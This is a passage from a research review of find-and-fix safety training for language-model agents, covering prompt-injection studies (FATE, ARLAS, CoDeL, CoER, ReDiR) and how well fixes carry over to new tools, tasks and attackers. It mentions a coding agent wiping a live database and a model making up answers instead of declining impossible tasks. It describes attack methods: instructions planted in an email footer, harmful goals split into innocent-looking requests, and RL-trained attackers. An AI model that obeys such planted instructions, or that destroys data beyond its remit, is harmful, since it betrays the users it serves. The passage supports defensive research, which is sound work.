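Most such projects stopped after one to three rounds. Eric Wallace and colleagues ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), on a task in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. Their models made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model. The experiment used a small set of passages, so the 20 rounds had far less to cover than they would for an agent with a browser.

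MART, by Ge and colleagues, replaces the crowdworkers with a second language model. In each round, the attacking model writes prompts, the target model trains on them together with safe answers, and the attacking model learns from the prompts that worked. According to *Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026), MART cut safety violations by up to 84.7% after four rounds and kept the target model helpful.

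*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds of a similar loop on the chat model Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker received no examples of known jailbreaks and had to discover its own ways of rewording harmful requests. The target's answers received scores from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing help with something harmful. On five published attack methods not used in training, the mean score fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after successive rounds. These are reductions of 43%, 40% and 29%, so the gains shrank even in proportion to the remaining score.

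The average leaves out some drawbacks. After one round, harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong were more successful than before on one of the two test sets, where their mean score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 harmless prompts written to look harmful, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

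### FATE: a model that repairs its own failures

Studies of agents rely heavily on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent reads while it handles office work, banking, travel or Slack messages for an honest user. In AgentHarm, a malicious user asks the agent to carry out tasks it should refuse, such as fraud or cybercrime.

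Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, used both benchmarks to test a loop called FATE. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to add the flight arrival time from a travel coordinator's latest email to a project note. The email's footer contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to forward it and never updates the note. On scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better, the verifier gives the run 0 for security, 0.25 for usefulness, 1 for avoiding over-refusal and 0.4 for valid tool use.

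The same model then receives the task, its failed trajectory and this feedback, and writes eight corrected versions of the run. FATE executes each version from the same starting state and scores it again, because many of them are unsafe, incomplete or refusals.

To choose among the repairs, FATE first discards any that fall below a minimum score for usefulness, over-refusal or tool use. For a legitimate task under attack, the minimums are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. It then discards a repair if another one is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. The survivors form what economists call a Pareto front, on which no repair can improve on one score without losing on another. A single number ranks the repairs on the front:

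$$r(a') = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m z_m(a') - \lambda \max_m w_m\big(1 - z_m(a')\big)$$

Here $a'$ is a repair, $z_m$ is its score on objective $m$, and $w_m$ is that objective's weight. For attacked tasks the weights are 0.35 for security, 0.30 for usefulness, 0.15 for avoiding over-refusal and 0.20 for tool use. The second term subtracts the largest weighted shortfall, which penalises a repair that does very badly on one objective. The table shows the rule applied to the travel note, with invented scores and $\lambda = 1$.

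| Repair | Security | Usefulness | Avoids over-refusal | Tool use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses the whole task | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Below the minimums |
| B: ignores the footer, adds only the arrival date | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | On the front, $r = 0.80$ |
| C: adds the arrival time, also copies the outside address into the note | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | On the front, $r = 0.84$ |
| D: adds only the date, also copies the address | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | Worse than B and C |

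Repair C ranks highest although it is less secure than B. FATE sets no minimum for security, so if all eight repairs followed the footer's instructions, one of them could still become a training example unless the tool-use check rejected it.

Each round selects 2,048 repairs, and the model fine-tunes on them. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes a group of eight new repairs for each failure, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average:

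$$A_i = r(a_i) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r(a_j)$$

The retrained model then attempts the development tasks again, which produces a new set of failures for the next round. In both training stages, the model's input includes the failed attempt and the verifier's feedback. A deployed agent has neither, so the method works only if practice at correcting known mistakes helps the model avoid them in the first place.

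After two rounds of the loop, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B in held-out AgentDojo tasks fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and the share of user tasks the model completed under attack rose from 13.2% to 39.2%. On AgentHarm, it complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. It also completed 84% of tasks with no attack, up from 74%, so the gains did not come from refusing more. Four other models with 8 to 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with attack success falling by about a third in each.

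FATE cut attack success by 33.5% relative to the untrained model, from 0.812 to 0.540, though the abstract presents this as a comparison with strong baselines. A simple tool filter, which limits the tools available to the agent and needs no retraining, reached 0.552. FATE beat the filter by 1.2 percentage points on attacks and 8 points on completed tasks (0.392 against 0.312). The evidence for FATE is much stronger on harmful requests, where the best alternative, a prompting method that has the model reflect on earlier failures, still had a compliance rate of 0.281.

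Yin and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method on Qwen3-8B:

| Variant | Attack success, AgentDojo | User tasks completed under attack | Harmful compliance, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.812 | 0.132 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuning on the failed runs themselves | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.750 |
| More ordinary training | 0.781 | 0.154 | 0.672 |
| One of the eight repairs, chosen at random | 0.642 | 0.258 | 0.328 |
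| Repairs without a second scoring | 0.621 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| No Pareto selection | 0.586 | 0.332 | 0.203 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.361 | 0.172 |
| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 0.568 | 0.344 | 0.172 |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 0.552 | 0.286 | 0.141 |
| Full method | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 |

On AgentDojo, randomly chosen repairs produce more than half of the improvement, so much of the benefit comes from having the model rewrite its failures. Choosing repairs for security alone gives nearly the same attack success rate as the full method but lowers the task completion rate by about ten points, so the more elaborate selection mainly preserves usefulness.

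Some of these differences are small for the size of the test. Almost every AgentHarm score in the paper is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a held-out set of about 64 requests. If so, 0.125 and 0.141 differ by a single request. The run with a quarter of the usual verifier calls also has the same four headline scores, to the third decimal, as the run with no second scoring. This match is a reason for caution, because it is surprising for separate experiments averaged over three random seeds.

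Over up to five rounds, attack success and harmful compliance fall for Qwen3-8B, while completed tasks and valid refusals rise. This is evidence against an early collapse, in which training on its own repairs makes the model worse. The results don't establish where the curves would level off or why. A plateau could mean the model has learned everything the development tasks can teach, or that it can no longer write repairs better than its current behaviour.

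More effort within each round seems to help little. Sampling 16 repairs per failure instead of eight lowered attack success only from 0.540 to 0.532. Model size made a larger difference. After the same two rounds, attack success against Qwen3-32B fell from 0.684 to 0.384.

In *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the loop changes the agent's instructions as well as its weights. A model proposes one edit at a time to the safety prompt or to a library of written safety procedures. The system then runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the edit only if the average reward rises by a set margin without a loss of safety, usefulness or execution quality. Afterwards the agent trains under the improved instructions. For Qwen3.5-4B, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, and the harm score on AgentHarm fell from 56.45 to 12.27. The acceptance test is useful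 in any loop because it catches some regressions before they enter the next round.

### Training the attacker alongside the agent

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to invent new attacks, whereas FATE mines failures from a fixed set. In the paper's method, ARLAS, a web agent holds made-up personal data such as a password. At every step the attacker adds text to the page the agent is reading, and it wins if any of the data appears in the agent's next tool call. The agent wins by finishing its task without a leak. It gets the same penalty for failing the task as for leaking data, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

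The agent and the attacker first learn by imitating successful runs by larger models, then go through fifteen rounds of reinforcement learning. The agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions, to keep strategies from cycling as they do in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker trains only against the newest agent.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which Gemma 3 12B leaked data on unseen web tasks. Each row is an attacker and each column is an agent, frozen at different stages of training.

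| Attacker | Untrained agent | After imitation | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 16 | 22 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Round 5 | 29 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Round 10 | 44 | 45 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| Round 15 | 55 | 53 | 45 | 42 | 37 |

Against any given attacker, the trained agent ends up safer than the untrained one. Against the strongest attacker, the leak rate falls from 55% to 37%. But when each agent faces the attacker from its own stage, the leak rate rises from 22% to 24%, 31% and then 37%. The attacker improved faster than the agent, and after 15 rounds there was no sign of the equilibrium that the theorems about self-play assume.

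Wang, Li and colleagues compared ARLAS with automated red teaming, in which a fixed attacker model rewrites its injections with a critic's help and only the agent's weights change. Averaged over four attackers, the ARLAS agent leaked data in 12% of runs, compared with 15% for the agent trained with automated red teaming and 19% for the untrained model. Without the pool of earlier attackers, ARLAS also leaked data in 15% of runs, so its advantage depended on training against those attackers. The comparison slightly favours ARLAS because the strongest of the four attackers came from its own training.

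The advantage nearly vanished on AgentDojo, which was not used in training. Attack success there was 6.3% for the untrained model, 5.4% for ARLAS and 6.5% for automated red teaming. For a second model, Qwen3 14B, the loop increased data leaks. The untrained agent leaked data in 12% of runs against the final attacker, and the fully trained agent did so in 17%. The trained agent also completed more of its tasks, which may have exposed it to more injections.

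### What happens when one side stands still

In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds on AgentDojo and separated the agent's progress from the attacker's. Their attacker searches a tree of choices: the step at which to plant the instruction, the kind of attack, and the wording. It favours attacks that the agent obeys only after several normal-looking steps, because these are the hardest to notice. The agent trains on the attacks that succeed, with a large penalty for obeying them and a smaller one for wasting a step of the user's task.

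When the attacker and the agent both kept learning, attack success fell unevenly from 29.4% to 3.2%. With the attacker frozen on AgentDojo's original attacks, attack success fell much faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. It reached zero only because the loop had run out of attacks to learn from, but a developer watching only this curve might have taken it for convergence and stopped there. In the main AgentDojo evaluation, the agent trained on the frozen attacks still had a 9.7% attack success rate, compared with 4.2% for the agent whose attacker kept evolving.

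With the agent frozen instead, attack success rose from 27.3% to 66.2% because the search got better at finding the agent's weaknesses.

Yang and colleagues then tested the trained agent, without further training, on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence under test. In one set 8.1% of attacks succeeded, and in the other 12.4%. Both rates were lower than those of the rival defences they tried, but two to three times the agent's rate on ordinary AgentDojo attacks.

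### When more rounds help less than better examples

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the ARLAS idea to seven office, shopping and travel domains taken from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The attacker can inject several times within one task, adjusting each attempt to how the agent responded to the last. The attacker and the agent also train against earlier versions of each other. After 430 steps of this training, an adaptive attacker's success rate against Qwen3.5-9B fell from 41.3% to 25.8%. Training only the agent, against fixed attack templates, left it at 31.0%.

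The largest improvement came from a single further stage, in which Zhang and colleagues used the attackers produced by the contest against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept runs in which the stronger model resisted the attack and finished the task, added some successful runs that contained no injection, and fine-tuned the agent on the resulting 5,760 examples. Attack success dropped from 25.8% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 55% to 76%.

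They then varied the starting model and the source of the demonstrations separately, keeping the amount of data the same. The table shows the attack success rate for each combination.

| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under the trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After the contest | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The contest contributed both a better starting model and better attacks. But when given demonstrations under ordinary fixed attacks, the untrained model reached 15.0%, well below the 25.8% the contest achieved alone. The agent learned more from demonstrations of safe, complete runs than from hundreds of steps of reward and penalty. This agrees with the reasoning behind DAgger, which also learns from an expert's actions.

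This is harder to reconcile with FATE, where repairs by a stronger outside model did slightly worse than the model's own (0.568 against 0.540). One likely reason is that when an outside model rewrites a smaller model's failed run, it may produce steps the smaller model can't reliably imitate. CoER's teachers instead faced live attacks from the start of the task, and those attacks were far more varied. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

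Zhang and colleagues froze the final agent and trained a new attacker against it, which succeeded at most 0.59% of the time. When four stored attackers each got two attempts at every case, the share of cases with at least one successful attack rose from 0.25% to 4.97%. On a separate benchmark, AgentLAB, with GPT-5.4 writing adaptive attacks, the agent failed in 14.1% of cases. It had failed in 15.8% before the demonstrations, so the stage that nearly eliminated successful attacks in the seven training domains made little difference on AgentLAB. AgentLAB's tasks and attacks differ from those used in training in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

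### Comparing the curves

The agent and chatbot studies describe improvement over very different stretches of training.

| Study | Length of the loop | Failure measure before | After | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | 3 rounds | 0.479 (harm score) | 0.115 | Five attack methods not used in training |
| Yin and colleagues | 2 rounds | 81.2% | 54.0% | Held-out AgentDojo tasks |
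| Wang, Li and colleagues | 15 rounds | 55% | 37% | Their strongest trained attacker, unseen web tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 rounds | 29.4% | 3.2% | The attacker as it evolved |
| Zhang and colleagues, contest only | 430 steps | 41.3% | 25.8% | An adaptive attacker, seven domains |
| The same, with demonstrations added | One further stage | 25.8% | 0.2% | The same |

Each round removes, on average, about 38% of the remaining failure for the chat model in CHASE, 18% for Qwen3-8B in FATE, and 22% for CoDeL when both sides learn. With CoDeL's attacker frozen, the first three rounds removed about 52% each. These results support the prediction of quick early gains, and the shrinking gains in CHASE fit the predicted tail.

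These studies can't tell a developer how many rounds to plan for, because the amount of work in a round differs between them. A round in FATE consists of 2,048 selected repairs and two training stages, while a round in ARLAS consists of about 2,000 short episodes and one update to each model. The studies also track success rates, not the number of new failure families per round.

Attack success rates before training differ just as much between studies. Untrained Gemma 3 12B followed 70.4% of AgentDojo's injected instructions in FATE and 6.3% in ARLAS. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B followed 76.8% in FATE and 18.9% in CoDeL. The groups probably used different attack wordings, task subsets and software for turning the model's text into tool calls. A weak agent can also look safe, because if it can't complete the user's task, it often can't complete the attacker's either. In ARLAS, the untrained Gemma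 finished only 24.4% of AgentDojo tasks. Attack success rates after training are therefore comparable only within a study.

A held-out test drawn from the training benchmark is also limited because its attacks share a style with those the agent has already seen. Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks. They kept each attacker's goal, the position of the planted text and the tool it targeted, but embedded the instruction in a plausible workflow, so that the agent made several reasonable calls before the harmful one. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a separate guard model that checks each step. Held-out cases in the original style would not have revealed this vulnerability.

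A low failure rate is also weaker evidence when the test set is small. By the rule of three, a model that refused all of about 64 harmful requests could still comply with nearly 5% of similar ones.

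## Tests of whether fixes hold with new tools, tasks and attackers

AgentLAB tested the CoER agent on new tasks and new attacks at once, so the agent's failures don't show which of the two its training couldn't handle. Other studies change fewer things at a time.

Suppose training has taught an agent to ignore the planted resignation email. The agent may still fail when the developer connects a new tool, a user asks for a new kind of work, or an attacker uses wording unlike anything in the training scenarios. The model has not changed in these cases, so a new failure means that the fix was narrower than the tests suggested. Later training does change the model. If the developer then trains the agent to write better code, exactly the same email may work again.

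### New tasks

Agents' skills often generalise to tasks they never trained on, but their caution does not. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) ask in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* whether better training could fix this or whether safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise. Their main result is a theorem about linear control, the textbook model of controlling a machine.

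In this model, the state of the machine at time $t$ is a list of numbers $x_t$, such as its position and speed. The controller picks an action $u_t$, and an outside disturbance $w_t$, such as wind, also moves the machine:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ are fixed. A task is a matrix $Q$ that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation, and a fixed matrix $R$ sets the penalty for acting. The best controller for each task multiplies the state by a matrix $K(Q)$, so an agent that can handle many tasks has in effect learned the function from $Q$ to $K$.

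The controller that ignores safety, $K_{\text{unsafe}}$, is designed for random disturbances that average out to zero. The safe controller, $K_{\text{safe}}$, is designed to do as well as possible against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Slutzky and colleagues compare how abruptly the two controllers change from task to task, using the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the controller to the change in the task that causes it. When the constant is small, similar tasks need nearly the same behaviour, so a learner can guess well on a task close to a familiar one. The learner has to see many more examples when the constant is large, because two similar tasks may then need very different behaviour.

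Under some technical conditions, the two constants satisfy

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\,\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is high when disturbances last longest in the direction where actions take the least effort and have the most effect.

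In one set of simulations, $\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, which makes the fraction $0.243/\|A\|$, where $\|A\|$ limits how much of a disturbance survives to the next step if the controller does nothing. At $\|A\| = 0.05$, the safe function is at least 4.9 times as steep as the other. At $\|A\| = 0.35$, the fraction is 0.69, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe function is steeper. In the simulations, the safe function was always steeper, even for random systems that violated the theorem's conditions.

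The dependence on $A$ arises because $A$ determines how quickly disturbances die away. If they die away quickly, an ordinary controller has little to do on any task, so its behaviour hardly changes between tasks. A controller built for the worst case still has to counter a badly timed disturbance, and how it should do so depends on which deviations the task penalises.

The paper supports this with three experiments. In each, one student model learns to copy a teacher that acts safely, and another learns to copy one that ignores safety.

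The first experiment uses the linear system, with ten-dimensional states and 1,000 tasks, 800 of them for training. The second uses a simulated four-rotor drone that has two seconds to fly to a target position. The student trains on 30 targets and is tested on ten new ones. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes in the air, and another withstands pushes of up to a fifth of the drone's weight.

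In the third experiment, a language model agent creates and updates records of clients and deals in a customer-management web application. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, learns to copy the actions of a teacher, GPT-5.2, on 24 kinds of task and is tested on six other kinds. The teacher's instructions either include seven safety rules or omit them.

One rule requires the agent to notify the user just before saving personal data such as a phone number. Another requires a warning before the agent fills in anything if the new record will contain no phone number or email address. Creating an account with only a name, instead of a name and a phone number, leaves out just one field, but it changes the safe behaviour from a notice at the end of the task to a warning at the start.

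| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer management | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

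For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. For the customer-management agent, it is the share of actions that don't match the teacher's exactly. The errors on training tasks come from fresh runs or states the student had not seen.

On familiar tasks, the students of safe and unsafe teachers did about equally well. On new tasks, the safe teacher's student had 119 times the error of the unsafe teacher's student in linear control, six to eight times in the quadcopter and 1.5 times in customer management. More data did not remove the gap in the linear system. In a variant where the students saw the correct controller for 64,000 tasks, the error on new tasks was 1,266 for the safe teacher's student and 14 for the unsafe teacher's.

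The customer-management result is the most relevant to language-model agents, but it has weaknesses. Exact matching counts a warning in different words as an error, and the safe teacher issues many more warnings. This can't fully explain the safe student's worse result on unfamiliar tasks, because it does nearly as well as the other student on familiar ones, though the wording of a warning may be harder to predict on an unfamiliar task. The error also measures how closely the student imitates the teacher, so it doesn't show how often the student broke a rule. The student never sees the rules, whereas a developer could put them in the agent's instructions.

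The theorem supports only a limited conclusion about language models. It covers disturbances but not forbidden states, and it uses steepness as a stand-in for how hard a function is to generalise. Steepness also depends on how one measures the distance between two tasks. For matrices that distance is fixed, but a language model forms its own internal representation of a task, and two jobs that look alike on paper may be far apart in that representation. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. The most reliable lesson for language models is that testing only on familiar kinds of task can understate error. The customer-management agent's error was 16.5% on new runs of familiar tasks and 25.9% on new kinds of task. A developer should therefore hold out whole kinds of task for testing.

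### New tools

An agent's existing tools can change because companies rename functions, rewrite documentation and retire old versions. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model in a simulated environment to look up places and do calculations with tools, and altered the tools after its success rate with the original ones came close to 100%.

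In the test closest to a safety rule, a tool kept its familiar name, but its new description forbade using it. Before training, the model's accuracy was 29.8 points lower on this test than on the original tools. After 800 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples, the gap was 50.4 points. The fine-tuning had taught the model to do the job but also to pick tools by name. Agents trained by reinforcement learning lost less accuracy, perhaps because wrong calls reduced their reward. Agents trained either way did badly when the new documentation reversed the order in which they had to call the tools.

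Lv and colleagues reduced the drop on the forbidden-tool test from 50.4 points to 4.1 by altering 30% of the training examples. They reworded tool names and descriptions, inserted unexpected feedback, or made the task impossible. Each alteration mostly fixed its own kind of failure. Rewording alone reduced the drop to 14.9 points, and unexpected feedback alone reduced it to 30.1. These experiments mainly measure competence, but a safety habit that depends on a tool's name would probably break in the same way. In the resignation grid, the scenario writer should vary the names and descriptions of the tools as well as the tools themselves.

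Brand-new tools are a harder test. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining can't keep up when agents connect to tools as they appear. They built the MT-AgentRisk benchmark from 365 harmful tasks across five tools: a file system, a web browser, a database, the note-taking service Notion and a terminal. The attacker is the user, who splits a harmful goal into several innocent-looking requests. For example, a user who wants to destroy a set of folders might first ask for a list of them and then ask the agent to delete each one. Splitting goals this way raised the attack success rate by an average of 16% across six models.

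Their defence, ToolShield, looks for weaknesses and addresses them without retraining the model. When a new tool arrives, the agent reads its documentation and writes test cases for ways it could cause harm, alone or together with tools the agent already has. It runs these cases in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and condenses the results into a list of lessons, which the developer adds to the agent's context. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the lessons reduced attack success on split-up tasks by 30% on average, and lessons from one model also helped others.

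A rival defence, MAGE, keeps a separate record of safety-relevant events during a run and checks each action against it before the agent acts. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a system on the same principle and compares it to the protected second copy of return addresses that some computers keep in case an attacker corrupts the first. The paper attributes agents' weakness over long runs partly to safety training that uses only short ones. A familiar task may therefore be new to an agent if it takes longer than the tasks in its safety training.

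In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared both defences with their own, ReDiR. They gave all three the same 55 file-system tasks to learn from and tested them in eight other domains: Notion, a terminal, a database and five websites. The agents ran on three open models. The table gives the attack success rate over the 295 tasks in the new domains.

| Model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
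|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ReDiR's highest rate in any single new domain was 13.3%, for Gemma on a shopping site. The agents deliberately stopped in 86% to 98% of all runs, so most of the avoided attacks were not simply failures at the task. ReDiR caused no refusals on 50 harmless tasks, 30 of them outside the file system, while MAGE caused five.

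The comparison is unfair to ToolShield, which is designed to explore each new tool. Dai and colleagues let it explore only the file system, so the table measures how far those lessons carry over to other tools. ReDiR requires white-box access, meaning that the developer can read and change the model's internal signals.

ReDiR keeps the model that chooses the agent's actions frozen instead of retraining it on scenarios. Before each action, a second copy of the model with a small trained add-on compresses the whole run so far into eight vectors, which the frozen model receives along with its ordinary input. The two copies can share memory, so the add-on takes up only a few megabytes. To build the training examples, Dai and colleagues stated each harmful goal outright to the frozen model and recorded how it declined. They then trained the add-on so that the frozen model would respond the same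 way when the goal was spread over several requests. A second training term kept the agent's behaviour on harmless tasks close to the original.

This resembles the method of Dhouib and colleagues, which also takes the target from the model's own behaviour in an easier version of the situation. On 30 harmful tasks, no attack succeeded when the frozen model supplied its own targets, but 36.7% succeeded when the targets came from Kimi-K2.5, a different and more capable model. FATE's repairs showed a much milder form of the same pattern.

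### Why caution carried over to new tools but not to new tasks

ReDiR learned from one tool domain and worked in eight others. Its agents had to learn something different from those in Slutzky and colleagues' study, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The correct response to every attack in MT-AgentRisk is to stop. The agent has to notice the harm, but it doesn't have to work out a new safe action for each task. The function from harmful tasks to safe actions is therefore constant, so the theorem's difficulty hardly arises. The customer-management rules and the drone's detours, by contrast, require a different safe action each time.

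The students also started with different knowledge. ReDiR's frozen model already declined most harmful goals when someone stated them plainly, and the add-on only had to restore that judgement when the evidence was scattered across a run. The customer-management student had to infer seven office rules from examples of 24 kinds of task.

ReDiR did much less well on AgentDojo, where the agent should ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's work, so the right behaviour depends on the task. Attack success fell from 20.7% to 13.1% for Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% for Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% for Gemma. MAGE brought all three rates to 1.2% or less, but Qwen then completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks instead of 83.5%. ReDiR's weaker result fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because the kind of attack changed along with the kind of answer. A cleaner test would keep the eight tool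 domains and use hazards that call for a warning, a request for confirmation or a modified action.

Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to expect refusals to carry over further than careful conduct. A developer fixing a lapse in care, such as when the coding agent wiped a live database by running tests, should plan on more scenarios and a wider range of tasks than for a failure to refuse.

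### New attackers

A hardened model often looks safe because the test attacks are older than the defence. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model to attack particular targets, including the hardened model Meta-SecAlign, and tested the attacker on 100 held-out cases.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Newly trained attacker |
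|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 21% | 98% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

The attackers were often specific to their targets. One that succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 92% of cases succeeded against GPT-5 in none and against Claude 4 Sonnet in 2%. Others transferred to new models. The attacker that achieved the 99% in the table had trained against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign and an easier Llama model, but never against the 70B version. Developers therefore learn little from their model's resistance to attacks made for another model, and should train an attacker against their own model.

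A 72% success rate against GPT-5 could come from only a few separate weaknesses. Wen and colleagues found that an attacker tended to settle on one approach that worked for almost any goal, and that rewarding variety mostly produced superficial changes. Counted by family, such an attacker may have found a single gap. One round of training might close it, and the next attacker would then have to find another.

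These models date from 2025. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke twelve published defences, raising attack success from nearly zero to over 90%. Developers have since hardened their models considerably. By autumn 2026, attacks from a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

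Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then used teams of cooperating AI agents to attack a range of models in 100 new scenarios. In each, the aim was to make the model call an irrelevant tool with exactly the specified arguments. They switched off Gemini's usual safeguards, so the results are for the models alone. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 attempts.

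| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

A developer whose best attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash would have found no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon, but a stronger attacker broke it in 13% of the scenarios in 150 attempts and 34% in 320. Every attacker in the table broke three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in at least 91% of scenarios.

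The strongest attacker also did better when it could learn between scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it broke 66% of scenarios with a fixed stock of ideas and 95% when it could add each success to the stock before moving on. Real attackers can do this too, so a red team that starts from scratch on every case will underestimate them.

The table also shows that the share of scenarios broken by the same strongest attacker falls from 97% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13% for Gemini 4 Argon. When each model faces an attacker of its own generation, the share goes from 83% to 18%, 27% and 13%. In ARLAS, the matching comparison showed the opposite trend. The Gemini models differ in general ability as well as in safety training, though, so the improvement does not measure how much the find-and-fix loop achieved.

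The scenarios may make the models look weaker than they would be against real attackers, because an irrelevant but harmless tool call gives the model no reason for suspicion, while a request to send money abroad might. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model respects the user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also note that a series of harmless steps can add up to harm. With Google's outside safeguards switched on, a weaker version of their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios for Gemini 3.6 Flash in 25 attempts.

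Fixes outside the model can be less vulnerable to new attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defenses against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easy because a program can search for a known secret. A program can't similarly check whether a resignation letter reflects the user's wishes without asking the user.

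### Later training

There is less evidence on whether later training weakens a fix. A direct test would fix a family of failures, train the agent on something unrelated, and then measure those failures again. CHASE came close to such a test by accident, when a round of safety training made harmful requests in languages such as Zulu succeed more often.

In experiments by Lv and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary successful runs made a model less likely to decline impossible tasks, even though the data contained nothing unsafe. Some of the test tasks were impossible because a necessary tool had failed and the agent had no alternative. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B recognised this and declined 12.2% of the time, and otherwise usually made up an answer. After 200 steps, it declined 0.3% of the time, and the rate then stayed at or below 0.2% through 800 steps. Every training example had ended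 in success, so none showed a case where the right response was to give up.

The 12.2% came from a weak habit that nobody had deliberately trained, so this is not quite a case of a fix being undone. But the same remedy probably applies to both. When Lv and colleagues mixed their altered examples, including some impossible tasks, into the same training, the model declined in at least 97.8% of cases at every stage. A model trained with 20% altered examples declined 90.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% at 30%. This gives developers a reason to include old scenario families in every later round of training, even rounds unrelated to safety.

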